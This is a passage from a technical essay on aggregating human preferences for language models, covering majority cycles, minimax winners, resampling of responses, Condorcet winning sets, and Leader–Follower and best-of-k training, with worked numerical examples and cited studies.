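The Arena figure is small compared with the running example, where the same calculation with equal weight on each pair gives a circular part of about 86%. A circular part need not involve a majority cycle. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, A is the clear winner, but the Bradley–Terry prediction for A over C, based on the first two pairs, is 69%, and the discrepancy counts as circular. No single trio of models stood out after Xing corrected for the number of trios.

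The votes also come from different prompts and people. Pooling them can create a cycle among models even when every prompt has an agreed best response, as happened with the three assistants. Xing acknowledges this but prefers to explain the cycles by limited attention, where people notice the relevant difference more easily in some pairs than in others.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds another failure of scores in 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. The paper suggests this is because people judge near-copies on the few details where they differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the models, so the mismatch is evidence against the Bradley–Terry formula, not of cycles.

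A separate experiment in the same paper shows the effect of pooling data across prompts. When AI judges chose among three answers, a near-copy took votes mainly from the answer it resembled in the pooled data, but this pattern was weaker within a single prompt. A developer who wants to know how often a policy should randomise needs data for individual prompts.

### Single people and AI judges

Cycles in one person's judgments would be a different phenomenon, since they would not come from combining several consistent rankings. Zhu and colleagues found no such cycles in their released data, but their procedure made cycles unlikely. Designers kept comparing the images until their ranking settled, and the researchers then fitted a single ranking to each designer's choices.

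People's preferences can be inconsistent without being cyclic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human preference scores, often gave inconsistent scores to pairs of similar prompts. This suggests that a person's answer can depend on wording or mood. It doesn't show whether people's preferences are cyclic, because a cycle requires at least three comparisons among the same responses.

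AI judges are easier to test because they can compare any number of pairs. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) checks each instruction separately. Three models respond, a judge model compares each pair of responses, and the researchers record whether the verdicts are consistent. They chose trios ranging from three models clearly separated in quality to trios in which two were nearly equal. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), work on AI judges has found that inconsistent trios are more common when the items are close in quality.

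Style is one source of these inconsistencies. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took responses that a judge model had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then reversed its choice in about 35% of cases when it compared responses in pairs, compared with 9% when it scored each response separately. A judge that decides some pairs on substance and others on style could easily prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

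In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven language models repeatedly compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case, the choices were too inconsistent to fit a single ranking with random noise, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed. When choosing whom a runaway car should hit, one model picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

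Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several internally consistent rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. They compare this to the voting paradox and note that aggregates can mislead because a user receives only one sampled response. The explanation is plausible for jokes and moral dilemmas. But the inconsistencies also appeared for city populations, which have one correct order, so at least some of them must be mistakes rather than competing values.

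Developers often train with a language model in place of human judges. If the judge's preferences form a cycle at some prompt, Nash learning will produce a mixture of responses there even if users have a clear favourite. The variety would reflect the judge's inconsistency, and the policy would sometimes give users a response that most of them like less than the favourite. So the rate of cycles among AI judges is not a reliable estimate of the rate among people.

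### Measuring the win rate at each prompt

To check a guarantee for each prompt, evaluations would have to report how win rates vary between prompts, but they usually report the mean. Munos and colleagues give one average for each pair of models, and Huang and colleagues summarise their best model with a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. A mean near one half could come from a close contest at every prompt, or from a policy that wins easily at half of the prompts and loses badly at the rest.

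The obstacle is partly the number of judgments required. Estimating the win rate at one prompt to within ten percentage points takes about 100 independent judgments of that prompt. Five judgments, as in the design data, leave a standard error of up to 22 points. With only one judgment per prompt, even an unlimited number of prompts cannot distinguish the two possibilities, because each result is just a win or a loss.

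Measuring the overall spread of win rates across prompts takes far fewer judgments, only two per prompt, each from a different person who sees freshly sampled responses. If the win rate is 50% at every prompt, the two judgments will agree half the time. If it is 70% at half the prompts and 30% at the others, they will agree 58% of the time, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 1.6 points, small enough to tell the two cases apart.

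## Users who ask for another response

Chatbots commonly have a button that lets a user who dislikes a response ask for another (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). *Resampling* means making a fresh draw from the same policy for the same prompt, with the same probabilities as before.

The value of a second response depends on what the user does with it. Some users replace the first response with the second, some choose whichever they prefer, and some keep asking until a response satisfies them.

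### Replacing a response or keeping the better one

Suppose the policy in the running example has drawn A, and every user replaces it with a fresh draw. Half of them get A again, a quarter get a response they prefer to A, and a quarter get one they like less. The last two groups are the same size because A, like every response in the support, wins half of its comparisons with a fresh draw.

| First response | New response is better | New response is the same | New response is worse |
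|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| C | 35% | 30% | 35% |

The balance holds only on average over all users. Type 1 users who got A already have their favourite, so a new draw can only hurt them. Type 2 users who got A have their last choice, so a new draw can't hurt them. Type 3 users have a 30% chance of moving up to C and a 20% chance of moving down to B. If type 1 users kept A and everyone else drew again, 25% of all users would gain and 5% would lose.

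Users who can go back to the first response lose only time by drawing again. On average over the first draw, 31% of users prefer the second response, and the rest keep the first. Two draws differ 62% of the time, and either order is equally likely, so the response a user prefers comes second in half of those cases. This argument works for any policy, so the benefit of going back does not depend on the one-half guarantee. A policy that gave each of the three responses a third of the time would do slightly better, at 33%.

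### The chance of reaching a favourite

If the policy gives a user's favourite with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in k draws is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| User type | Favourite | 1 draw | 2 draws | 3 draws | 10 draws | Average draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 99.9% | 2 |
| Type 2 | B | 20% | 36% | 48.8% | 89.3% | 5 |
| Type 3 | C | 30% | 51% | 65.7% | 97.2% | 3.3 |
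| All users | | 34.5% | 55.4% | 68.5% | 95.5% | 3.4 |

Pásztor and colleagues do this calculation for three equally large types of user, where the minimax winner gives each response a third of the time. Every user then has a 56% chance of seeing their favourite within two draws and a 70% chance within three. They use the example to show a mismatch between training a model on a population's preferences and using it to answer repeated requests from one user with a single taste.

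A policy that does as well as the minimax winner on one draw can do better over several draws. Drawing each response in proportion to the number of users who favour it gives 34.5% of users their favourite on the first draw, the same share as the minimax winner. Within three draws, 71.2% of users get their favourite, compared with 68.5% under the minimax winner. The minimax winner draws A half the time, and many of those draws repeat a response the user has already seen.

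If users accept any response except their last choice, type 1 users need 1.4 draws on average, type 2 users need 2, and type 3 users need 1.25. Type 2 users still need the most because the policy gives their last choice half the time.

Other users give up before they see their favourite response. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the variety of a model's responses, assumes that a user asks for another response with a fixed probability s each time, and sets s at 0.8. If p is the chance that any one response is the user's favourite, the chance x of ever seeing it satisfies x = p + (1 − p)sx, so x = p / (1 − s(1 − p)). With s = 0.8, x is 83%, 56% and 68% for types 1, 2 and 3.

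### Users who prefer a competitor to every draw

The one-half guarantee concerns a competitor, so we can also calculate how many users would still prefer a fixed competitor z after seeing k responses. For a given user, let q be the chance that they like a single draw less than z. The draws are independent, so the chance that they like all k less than z is q^k. The share of users who prefer z to everything they have seen is therefore the average of q^k over users.

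Take three equally large types, a policy that gives each response a third of the time, and A as the competitor. For type 1 users, who rank A first, B and C are both worse, so q is 2/3. Type 3 users like only B less than A, so their q is 1/3. Type 2 users rank A last, and their q is 0. The shares are:

- after one draw: (2/3 + 1/3 + 0) / 3 = 1/3
- after two draws: (4/9 + 1/9 + 0) / 3 = 5/27, or about 19%
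- after three draws: (8/27 + 1/27 + 0) / 3 = 1/9, or about 11%

By symmetry, B and C give the same figures. In the running example, the share depends on the competitor:

| Competitor | After 1 draw | After 2 draws | After 3 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 25% | 11% | 5.2% |
| Always B | 40% | 26% | 19% |
| Always C | 35% | 21% | 13% |

The figures for one draw are below 50% because they leave out ties, which happen whenever the policy draws the competitor's own response. B keeps the most supporters because type 2 users like it best and rarely get it.

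A user who preferred z to the first response will probably prefer z to the next one too, because the user judges both by the same taste. This means one user's results are not independent once we average over users, and raising the average q to the power k would be a mistake. In the symmetric case, that would predict 1/27 after three draws, a third of the true figure.

The average of q^k is at least the kth power of the average q and at most the average q. Under the one-half guarantee, the average q is at most one half, so at most half of users prefer any given competitor to all k draws. But the same limit already holds for a single draw, and the guarantee does not ensure that the share falls at all with more draws.

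### When asking again changes nothing

In the 51–49 case with two responses, the policy always gives the majority's favourite. With the other response as the competitor, q is 0 for 51% of users and 1 for the other 49%. Since 1^k is 1 for every k, those 49% stay dissatisfied however many times they ask.

Randomising doesn't always prevent this. In the earlier example, where 49% of users rank D first and the policy mixes only A, B and C, those users may see a new response each time they ask, but they never see D.

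A KL penalty helps in the two-response case because it keeps some of the original model's variety. The equilibrium policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(w/τ), where w is that response's win rate against the policy, and rescales the results. The two win rates differ by 0.01. If the original model gave each response half the time and τ is 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used, the policy gives the majority's favourite 78% of the time and the other response 22%. A user in the minority then has a 53% chance of seeing their favourite within three draws. The policy still wins 49.8% of comparisons against a competitor that always gives the majority's favourite, so a developer who expects users to ask again could reasonably accept the small loss. The benefit disappears if the original model hardly ever gave the minority's response.

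### The population that asks again

Users who ask for another response differ from users as a whole. Suppose the policy draws A and only users who don't rank it first ask again. Type 1 users, 40% of the total, rank A first and don't ask. The remaining users are type 2 (35% of the total) and type 3 (25%), so type 2 makes up 58% of those asking and type 3 makes up 42%.

All of these users prefer C to A, and 58% of them prefer B to both, so B is the Condorcet winner and there is no longer a cycle. Yet the policy again gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Among these users, it wins 43% of its comparisons with a competitor that always gives B, and only 27% with one that always gives C. The one-half guarantee still holds because it averages over the whole population, including the 40% who rank A first and do not ask again.

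Retraining the policy for the users who ask again would not please all of them either. The minimax winner for this group always gives B, which type 3 users like even less than the A they just rejected. Everyone in the group would prefer C to A, although a majority would rather have B. A policy could give C only if it took the rejected response into account, as the second policy of Pásztor and colleagues does.

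The selection continues if users keep asking until they get their favourite response, because type 1 users get theirs quickly while many type 2 users are still asking.

| Request | Share of all users who make it | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Second | 65.5% | 31% | 43% | 27% |
| Third | 44.7% | 22% | 50.2% | 27% |
| Fourth | 31.5% | 16% | 57% | 27% |

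By the third request, type 2 users are a majority, so B is the Condorcet winner among those asking, whichever responses they have seen.

Repeat requests affect any developer who learns from usage logs. Type 2 users are 35% of users but send 52% of requests, because they need five draws on average. Suppose the developer samples requests at random, asks the sender of each one to judge pairs of responses, and trains a new policy on the results. The new policy would always give B, although 65% of users prefer A.

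Irvine and colleagues proposed training signals like this for Chai, an app on which people chat with fictional characters and companions. One of their rules labels a response unsatisfactory if the user regenerated it and satisfactory otherwise. In the running example, the rule ranks A highest if it is applied only to first responses, because 60% of users who see A ask again, compared with 65% for B and 75% for C. It ranks B highest if it is applied to every response that users see, including regenerated ones, because users ask again after 48% of B's appearances, compared with 76% of A's and 75% of C's. The policy and the users' tastes are the same in both calculations, so the rankings differ only because the second calculation counts persistent users more than once.

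### How often people ask again

Real users who want a different response usually explain what was wrong rather than just repeat the request. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 4.77% of messages repeated a request with no new input, while 26.51% repeated one with feedback or clarification. Bare repeats make up about 6.5% of messages after the first in each conversation.

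When a user repeats a request within a conversation, the model's input includes its earlier response, so the probabilities may change. Neither kind of message is therefore strictly resampling. The figures also describe older models, and Jin and colleagues expect behaviour to change as models improve.

Programmers at Google repeat requests about as often. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) examined about 100,000 requests to an internal tool that edits selected code according to a short instruction. It counted a request as a repeat if the same instruction came again within ten minutes for nearly the same lines of code. Roughly 7% of requests were repeats, and in rare cases a programmer sent the same instruction up to 13 times.

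The overall rate includes many requests that went well the first time. After rejecting an edit, programmers made another request, reworded or not, 24.3% of the time and started typing the code themselves 33.5% of the time. These figures exclude occasional users of the tool. If type 2 users in the running example asked again at the 24.3% rate after each A or C, their chance of ever seeing B would be 25%, only slightly more than the 20% from one draw. Code editing differs from conversation, and chatbot users can't always write the answer themselves. Still, the option to resample helps much less if most dissatisfied users don't use it.

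Waiting may be one reason users don't ask for another response. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture site where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models. Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Asking a second question is different from asking for another response to the same one, but both require the user to wait again.

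On the same site, repeating a prompt does not always produce a new response. Since March 2026, when a model has already answered the same opening prompt, compar:IA has chosen at random between generating a new answer and showing a stored one. Reusing answers can make resampling much less effective. If a service replayed the user's own first response on half of their later requests, a type 2 user's chance of seeing B within three requests would fall from 48.8% to 35.2%.

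Stored answers also make it harder to compare old and new responses. On compar:IA, a fresh answer appears on the screen as the model writes it, while a stored one appears almost at once. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. Excluding ties, these texts won 57% of their comparisons when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. A user who regenerates a response and keeps the one they think better may therefore be judging how the text appeared as well as what it says.

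### How alike repeated responses are

Resampling can help only if the new response differs in a way that matters to the user. Zhang and colleagues count two responses as distinct if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They gave 20 models prompts that allow many good answers, drew ten responses per prompt from each model, and trained a classifier on human judgments to count the distinct ones. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76 and the small Llama 3.2 1B 6.74. The minimax winner in the running example would average 2.86 in ten draws, although it randomizes over only three responses. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the best car to buy in 2023, it recommended the same Toyota in all five of the answers they print.

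Those models are now old, but later measurements also show a lot of repetition. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

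Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the measurement with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model for metaphors on 12 topics and found an average similarity of 0.805, so newer models had not become more varied by this measure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated responses also stayed close together for all 38 models when measured with different embeddings.

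But Schaeffer and colleagues also show that a score of 0.8 doesn't establish that two responses express the same idea. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, which makes their embeddings similar even when their ideas differ. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. For example, a response that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief can score above 0.8. Responses to the same prompt still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas do, so this baseline doesn't account for all of the high scores. However, a user can't determine from the embedding scores alone how likely a second draw is to contain a new idea.

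Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what time was compared to in each of 750 metaphors written for one prompt. Among the 617 responses that settled on one comparison, 85% chose a river. This figure pools 15 models, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics. If a single model chose a river at the same rate, a user who dislikes river metaphors would get three in a row 62% of the time.

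Repetition of this kind doesn't prove that a policy is a bad minimax winner, because the minimax winner gives the river metaphor every time if a majority of people prefer it to each of the others. The studies of similarity don't test whether a majority does, and most of the models in them were probably not trained to be minimax winners. But the studies do suggest that q is close to 0 or 1 for many users of current models, so that asking again changes little.

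Users can get more variety by changing the request. Zhang and colleagues compared resampling the original prompt with asking for a different answer while the earlier ones stayed in the conversation. With eight answers per prompt, asking for a different answer made three leading models' answers roughly as varied as those of eight people who had each answered once. Resampling produced much less variety, although the models could evidently give other answers.

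## Policies designed to show several responses

Resampling ignores what the user has already seen. A developer who expects users to look at k responses can plan all k together. Each user needs only one response that suits them, so the aim is to keep the share of users who prefer some competitor z to every response in the set low.

In the running example, even a fixed pair, A and B, does slightly better than resampling. If everyone sees A and B, 25% of users (type 3) prefer C to both. After two draws from the minimax winner, 26% prefer B to everything they have seen. The other two fixed pairs do worse than resampling. If everyone sees A and C, 35% prefer B to both, and if everyone sees B and C, 40% prefer A to both.

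### Choosing the set at random

A lottery over the three pairs improves on any fixed pair. Suppose the developer shows A and B with probability 0.43, A and C with probability 0.30, and B and C with probability 0.27. C is missing 43% of the time, and when it is, only the 25% of users who are type 3 prefer it to the pair shown. On average, then, about 11% of users (0.43 × 25%) prefer C to the pair. The figures for A and B are also about 11%.

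For every k and every population, some lottery over sets S of k responses satisfies

average share of users who prefer z to all of S ≤ 1/(k+1) for every competitor z.

The bound is one third for two responses, one quarter for three and one tenth for nine. To prove this, suppose first that the developer knows the distribution q that the competitor samples from, and draws k responses independently from q. Together with the competitor's response, that makes k + 1 independent draws from q. For any given user, at most one draw is better than all the others, and by symmetry it is equally likely to be any of them. The competitor's response is therefore better than all k of the developer's with probability at most 1/(k+1). This is true for each user, so it is true on average, and by the minimax theorem the developer can do as well without knowing q. When k is 1 and a tie counts as half, this is the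 earlier existence proof and the lottery is the minimax winner.

This result comes from research on electing committees. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) started from the idea that any group with 1/k of the voters can claim one seat on a committee of k. A committee is stable if no such group agrees on an outside candidate whom they all prefer to every member. The paper defined a *stable lottery* as a lottery over committees that meets this condition on average, and proved that one always exists, which gives a bound of 1/k. *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (Jiang, Munagala and Wang, 2019) then gave the symmetry argument, which yields the bound of 1/(k+1).

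*Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) shows that no lower bound holds for every population. If k of m responses are shown and every ranking is equally common, then under the best lottery a share (1/(k+1)) × (1 − k/m) of users prefer a given competitor to all k. With two responses shown out of 100, that is 32.7%. In the running example the share is 11% because there are only three responses.

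*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* points out that the bound also gives any response that more than 1/(k+1) of users rank first some chance of appearing, since otherwise a competitor could always offer it. A smaller group may never see its favourite. With two responses, the threshold is one third, so the guarantee covers the favourites of types 1 and 2, who make up 40% and 35% of users, but not that of type 3, at 25%.

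### Fixed sets

The bound for lotteries holds ex ante, before the set of responses is drawn. When the lottery in the running example draws B and C, 40% of users prefer A to both. A guarantee for the set that users actually see has to be weaker.

Cheng and colleagues give an example with six voters and six candidates. Three voters rank a, b and c in a cycle and put d, e and f below them, while the other three rank d, e and f in a cycle and put a, b and c below. Any committee of three has at most one member from one of the cycles, so at least two of the six voters (33%) prefer the same outside candidate to every member of the committee. If a lottery instead picks two members from one cycle and one from the other, all at random, the share of voters who prefer any given candidate to the whole committee averages 11%.

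In 2011 Elkind, Lang and Saffidine asked how large a committee must be to ensure that no majority prefers an outside candidate to every committee member. They called such a committee a *Condorcet winning set*. A Condorcet winner is a winning set of size one, and in the running example any two responses form a winning set.

They showed that for m candidates a set of size log₂ m, rounded up, is always enough. Some candidate always beats at least half of the others, so one can build the set by adding that candidate, removing every candidate it beats, and repeating with the rest. For 1,000 candidates, this takes at most ten rounds. But the candidates for a language model are all the texts it could write, and for responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is about 1,560 responses.

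Jiang and colleagues' work on committees showed that the limit on the size of a winning set need not depend on the number of candidates. Charikar and colleagues note that this work implies a limit of 32, which they lowered to six. *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) lowered it to five, using a market equilibrium in which each voter faces personal prices for the candidates. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, June 2026) gives a short proof that doesn't use a market.

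The short proof defines a response's rank for a user as the probability that the user prefers it to a random draw from some distribution D. The proof also uses a threshold t, chosen between 0 and 1.

1. There is a distribution D for which no response has a rank above t among more than a share 1 − t of users. For any D, the responses that D itself draws meet this limit on average, because a random draw lands in the top 1 − t of a user's ranking at most that often. A fixed-point theorem then supplies a D whose own responses do at least as well as any other response.
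2. Draw k responses from D. For each user, the probability that all k land in the bottom t of the ranking is at most tᵏ. At least one particular set of k responses therefore fails at most a share tᵏ of users in this way.
3. Anyone who prefers a competitor to that whole set either belongs to this share tᵏ or gives the competitor a rank above t. Together these users make up at most 1 − t + tᵏ of the population.

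The best choice of t is k^(−1/(k−1)), and the limit becomes

1 − (k−1)/k^(k/(k−1)).

For k = 5, t is 0.669 and the two shares are 33.1% and 13.4%. They add up to 46.5%, which is less than half, so five responses are always enough for a Condorcet winning set. For k = 4, the formula gives 52.8%, which is slightly too high to show that four responses are always enough.

| Responses shown | Limit for the best lottery over sets | Limit for the best fixed set | Share that every fixed set can face |
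|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 75% | nearly 66.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 61.5% | nearly 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 52.8% | nearly 40% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 46.5% | nearly 33.3% |

The last column, 2/(k+1), comes from populations constructed so that every fixed set does badly. For two responses, the construction starts with a symmetric cycle of A, B and C and replaces each response with a long cycle of variants. If the developer shows one variant of A and one of B, nearly everyone prefers some other variant of A to the one shown. Two of the three user types also rank every variant of A above every variant of B, so that other variant beats both shown responses for almost two thirds of users.

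Two responses aren't always enough for a winning set, and the smallest number that always works is three, four or five. Charikar and colleagues report that a computer search through small elections found none that needed more than three. Before their paper, nobody had shown even that it's always possible to pick two responses so that no third is preferred to both by more than 99% of voters.

Reducing the opposition to 10% requires much larger sets. A lottery needs at most nine responses, while a fixed set may need 19 or more. Fifty responses are always enough for a fixed set, because Song and colleagues also proved a bound of about 4.91/k.

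### Reading the responses and choosing one

All these results assume that users read the k responses and choose the one they like best. If users in the running example see A and B but pick one at random, 42.5% prefer C to their pick, instead of the 25% who prefer C to both. An automatic selector that doesn't know individual tastes can do worse. If it gives everyone whichever of the two most people prefer, it picks A, and 60% of users would rather have C. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* acknowledges that people may not want to read many responses and that selectors make mistakes.

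The small winning sets also depend on different users preferring different responses in the set. Song and colleagues note that no fixed size is enough if a single member of the set must beat the competitor by a majority. If 49% support is enough, the size can be bounded, but the best bound they cite is 3,927 responses.

Song and colleagues also doubt that the best member is the right comparison for a large set. A conference that accepts 20 papers can't justify rejecting another just because each reviewer prefers one of the accepted papers. They therefore study sets in which the outsider is compared with each person's second-best member, or third-best, and so on. For the second-best and a majority threshold, their bound is 19 members. But a chatbot user who needs only one answer has little use for the second-best, so the original criterion seems better for chatbots.

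### A second policy that sees the first response

Many chatbots show one response at a time. Pásztor and colleagues designed Stackelberg learning for this case. A *Leader* answers the prompt, and then a *Follower*, which sees the prompt and the Leader's actual response, gives another answer. Training rewards the Follower for beating that response and the Leader for holding up against the Follower. Without KL penalties, the objective is

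max over π of min over ω of the average P(y ≻ y′),

where the Leader π produces y from the prompt and the Follower ω produces y′ from the prompt and y. For a third response, the Follower answers its own previous one.

The Follower sees the draw, so the Leader does best with the Simpson–Kramer choice, which is A in the running example. The Follower replies with C, which beats A, and then with B, which beats C.

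| Method | Users who have seen their favourite after 1 response | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling the minimax winner | 34.5% | 55.4% | 68.5% |
| Leader and Follower | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| A, then B, then C | 40% | 75% | 100% |

In the symmetric cycle, resampling has a 56% chance of reaching a user's favourite within two responses. Pásztor and colleagues give a 67% chance for Leader and Follower, which always reaches the favourite within three.

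The gain in that example comes entirely from not repeating a response. Any method that showed each of the three responses once, in any order, would have the same success rates. In the running example, a plain list does better than the Follower after two responses. The Follower chooses C because 60% of all users prefer it to A, but most users who ask again after seeing A like B best.

The method also fails where resampling fails, as in the 51–49 case with two responses. The Leader gives the majority's favourite. The Follower would win 49% of comparisons by giving the other response and tie at 50% by repeating the Leader's, so it repeats the Leader's. The minority never sees its favourite, however often it asks. The Follower switches only when some response beats the current one, so the method helps when preferences form a cycle but offers little to a minority that always loses the vote.

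Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of about 11,800 dialogues that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They fitted a preference model to the ratings and trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to play both roles. As Follower, the model also received the first response and an instruction to improve it. Its second response won 60.5% of comparisons with its first.

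When the same base model was trained with Nash learning and asked to improve its own responses in the same way, its revisions won only 49.3% of comparisons with the originals. The figure was 40.3% for a version trained on a reward model, so asking for an improvement made its responses worse. The Leader's first responses were about as good as the Nash-trained model's, winning 50.3% of comparisons with them. Most of the benefit therefore came from training the model to revise.

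However, a preference model judged the responses, and the policies had been trained on its judgments. The model also represents the annotators as a group, so the experiment shows that the second response is more popular than the first. The experiment doesn't test whether a dissatisfied user finds a favourite sooner, which is what the 67% refers to.

Pásztor and colleagues also trained a model with eight billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, its length-adjusted win rate was 35.0% as Leader and 44.6% as Follower. But on IFEval, which checks by program whether a response obeys explicit instructions, its accuracy was 71.7% as Leader and only 61.9% as Follower. The model showed a similar gap before this training, with 67.5% as Leader and 59.9% as Follower, and Pásztor and colleagues suspect that the Follower's longer input is the cause. A user who asks for another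 response could therefore get one that GPT-4 would rate higher but that ignores part of the request.

The Follower also has no information about the user. Pásztor and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that future versions could ask people what they prefer.

### Training one policy for the best of k samples

Training a model to produce sets of k responses is harder than training it to produce single responses, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with k. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* proves that training on sets isn't necessary to achieve the bound of 1/(k+1), since some ordinary single-response policy achieves it when sampled k times independently.

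The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player chooses a policy and draws one response from it, and a player wins if the user prefers that player's response to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy π. By symmetry, each player then wins with probability at most 1/(k+1). No player can gain by switching policies at an equilibrium, so a response from any other policy beats all k draws from π with probability at most 1/(k+1).

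For two draws in the running example, π gives A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. At most 18% of users prefer any given competitor to both draws, compared with 26% for the minimax winner and 11% for the best lottery over pairs. The lottery does better because it never shows the same response twice. If a user looks at only one response, π does slightly worse than the minimax winner, with a worst win rate of 47.7% instead of 50%.

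The improvement is larger in the 51–49 case, where the figure for the minimax winner stays at 49%. The equilibrium policy for two draws gives the majority's favourite 50.5% of the time, and whichever response it is compared with, only 12.5% of users prefer that response to both draws. The policy does slightly worse on a single draw, and the general guarantee for a single draw weakens further as k, the number of draws the policy is trained for, grows. If a user looks at only j of the k draws, *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* guarantees only that a share j/(k+1) of users don't prefer the competitor. For a policy trained for nine draws, that share is 10% on the first response.

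If the competitor also shows several responses, sampling j times from a policy, the best policy for k draws is guaranteed to do at least as well in a fraction k/(k+j) of cases. Two services that each show three responses can therefore each guarantee doing at least as well as the other half the time. The guarantee is weaker if the competitor can choose its responses together as a set. In that case, five responses are enough to guarantee doing at least as well as a set of three half the time.

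This theory allows majority cycles. Users may differ in any way, as long as each has a consistent ranking or makes noisy choices as in the Luce model. The counting step works even for a person with circular preferences, because at most one of k + 1 responses can beat all the others, but such a person may have no favourite in the set.

Other methods with similar names have different aims. In mathematics and programming, researchers train models for *pass@k*, which counts a success if at least one of k attempts is correct. Correctness doesn't depend on who is asking, so cycles don't arise. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, by Wu and others, also uses a game with many players, but each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others, taken one at a time. The minimax winner is also an equilibrium of that game, so solving the game gives no better guarantee for repeated samples.

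*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* sets out a training algorithm but reports no experiments with language models. An experiment would need a different kind of data from Nash learning, because pairwise preferences don't determine how many users prefer a competing response to every response in a set. For example, the two populations from the discussion of random dictatorship have identical pairwise preferences. In one, half the users rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, so showing A and C gives everyone their favourite. In the other, the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B, so showing A and C leaves half the users preferring B. To tell these populations apart, a developer has to ask people to choose among three responses at once, or record which comparisons came from the same person.
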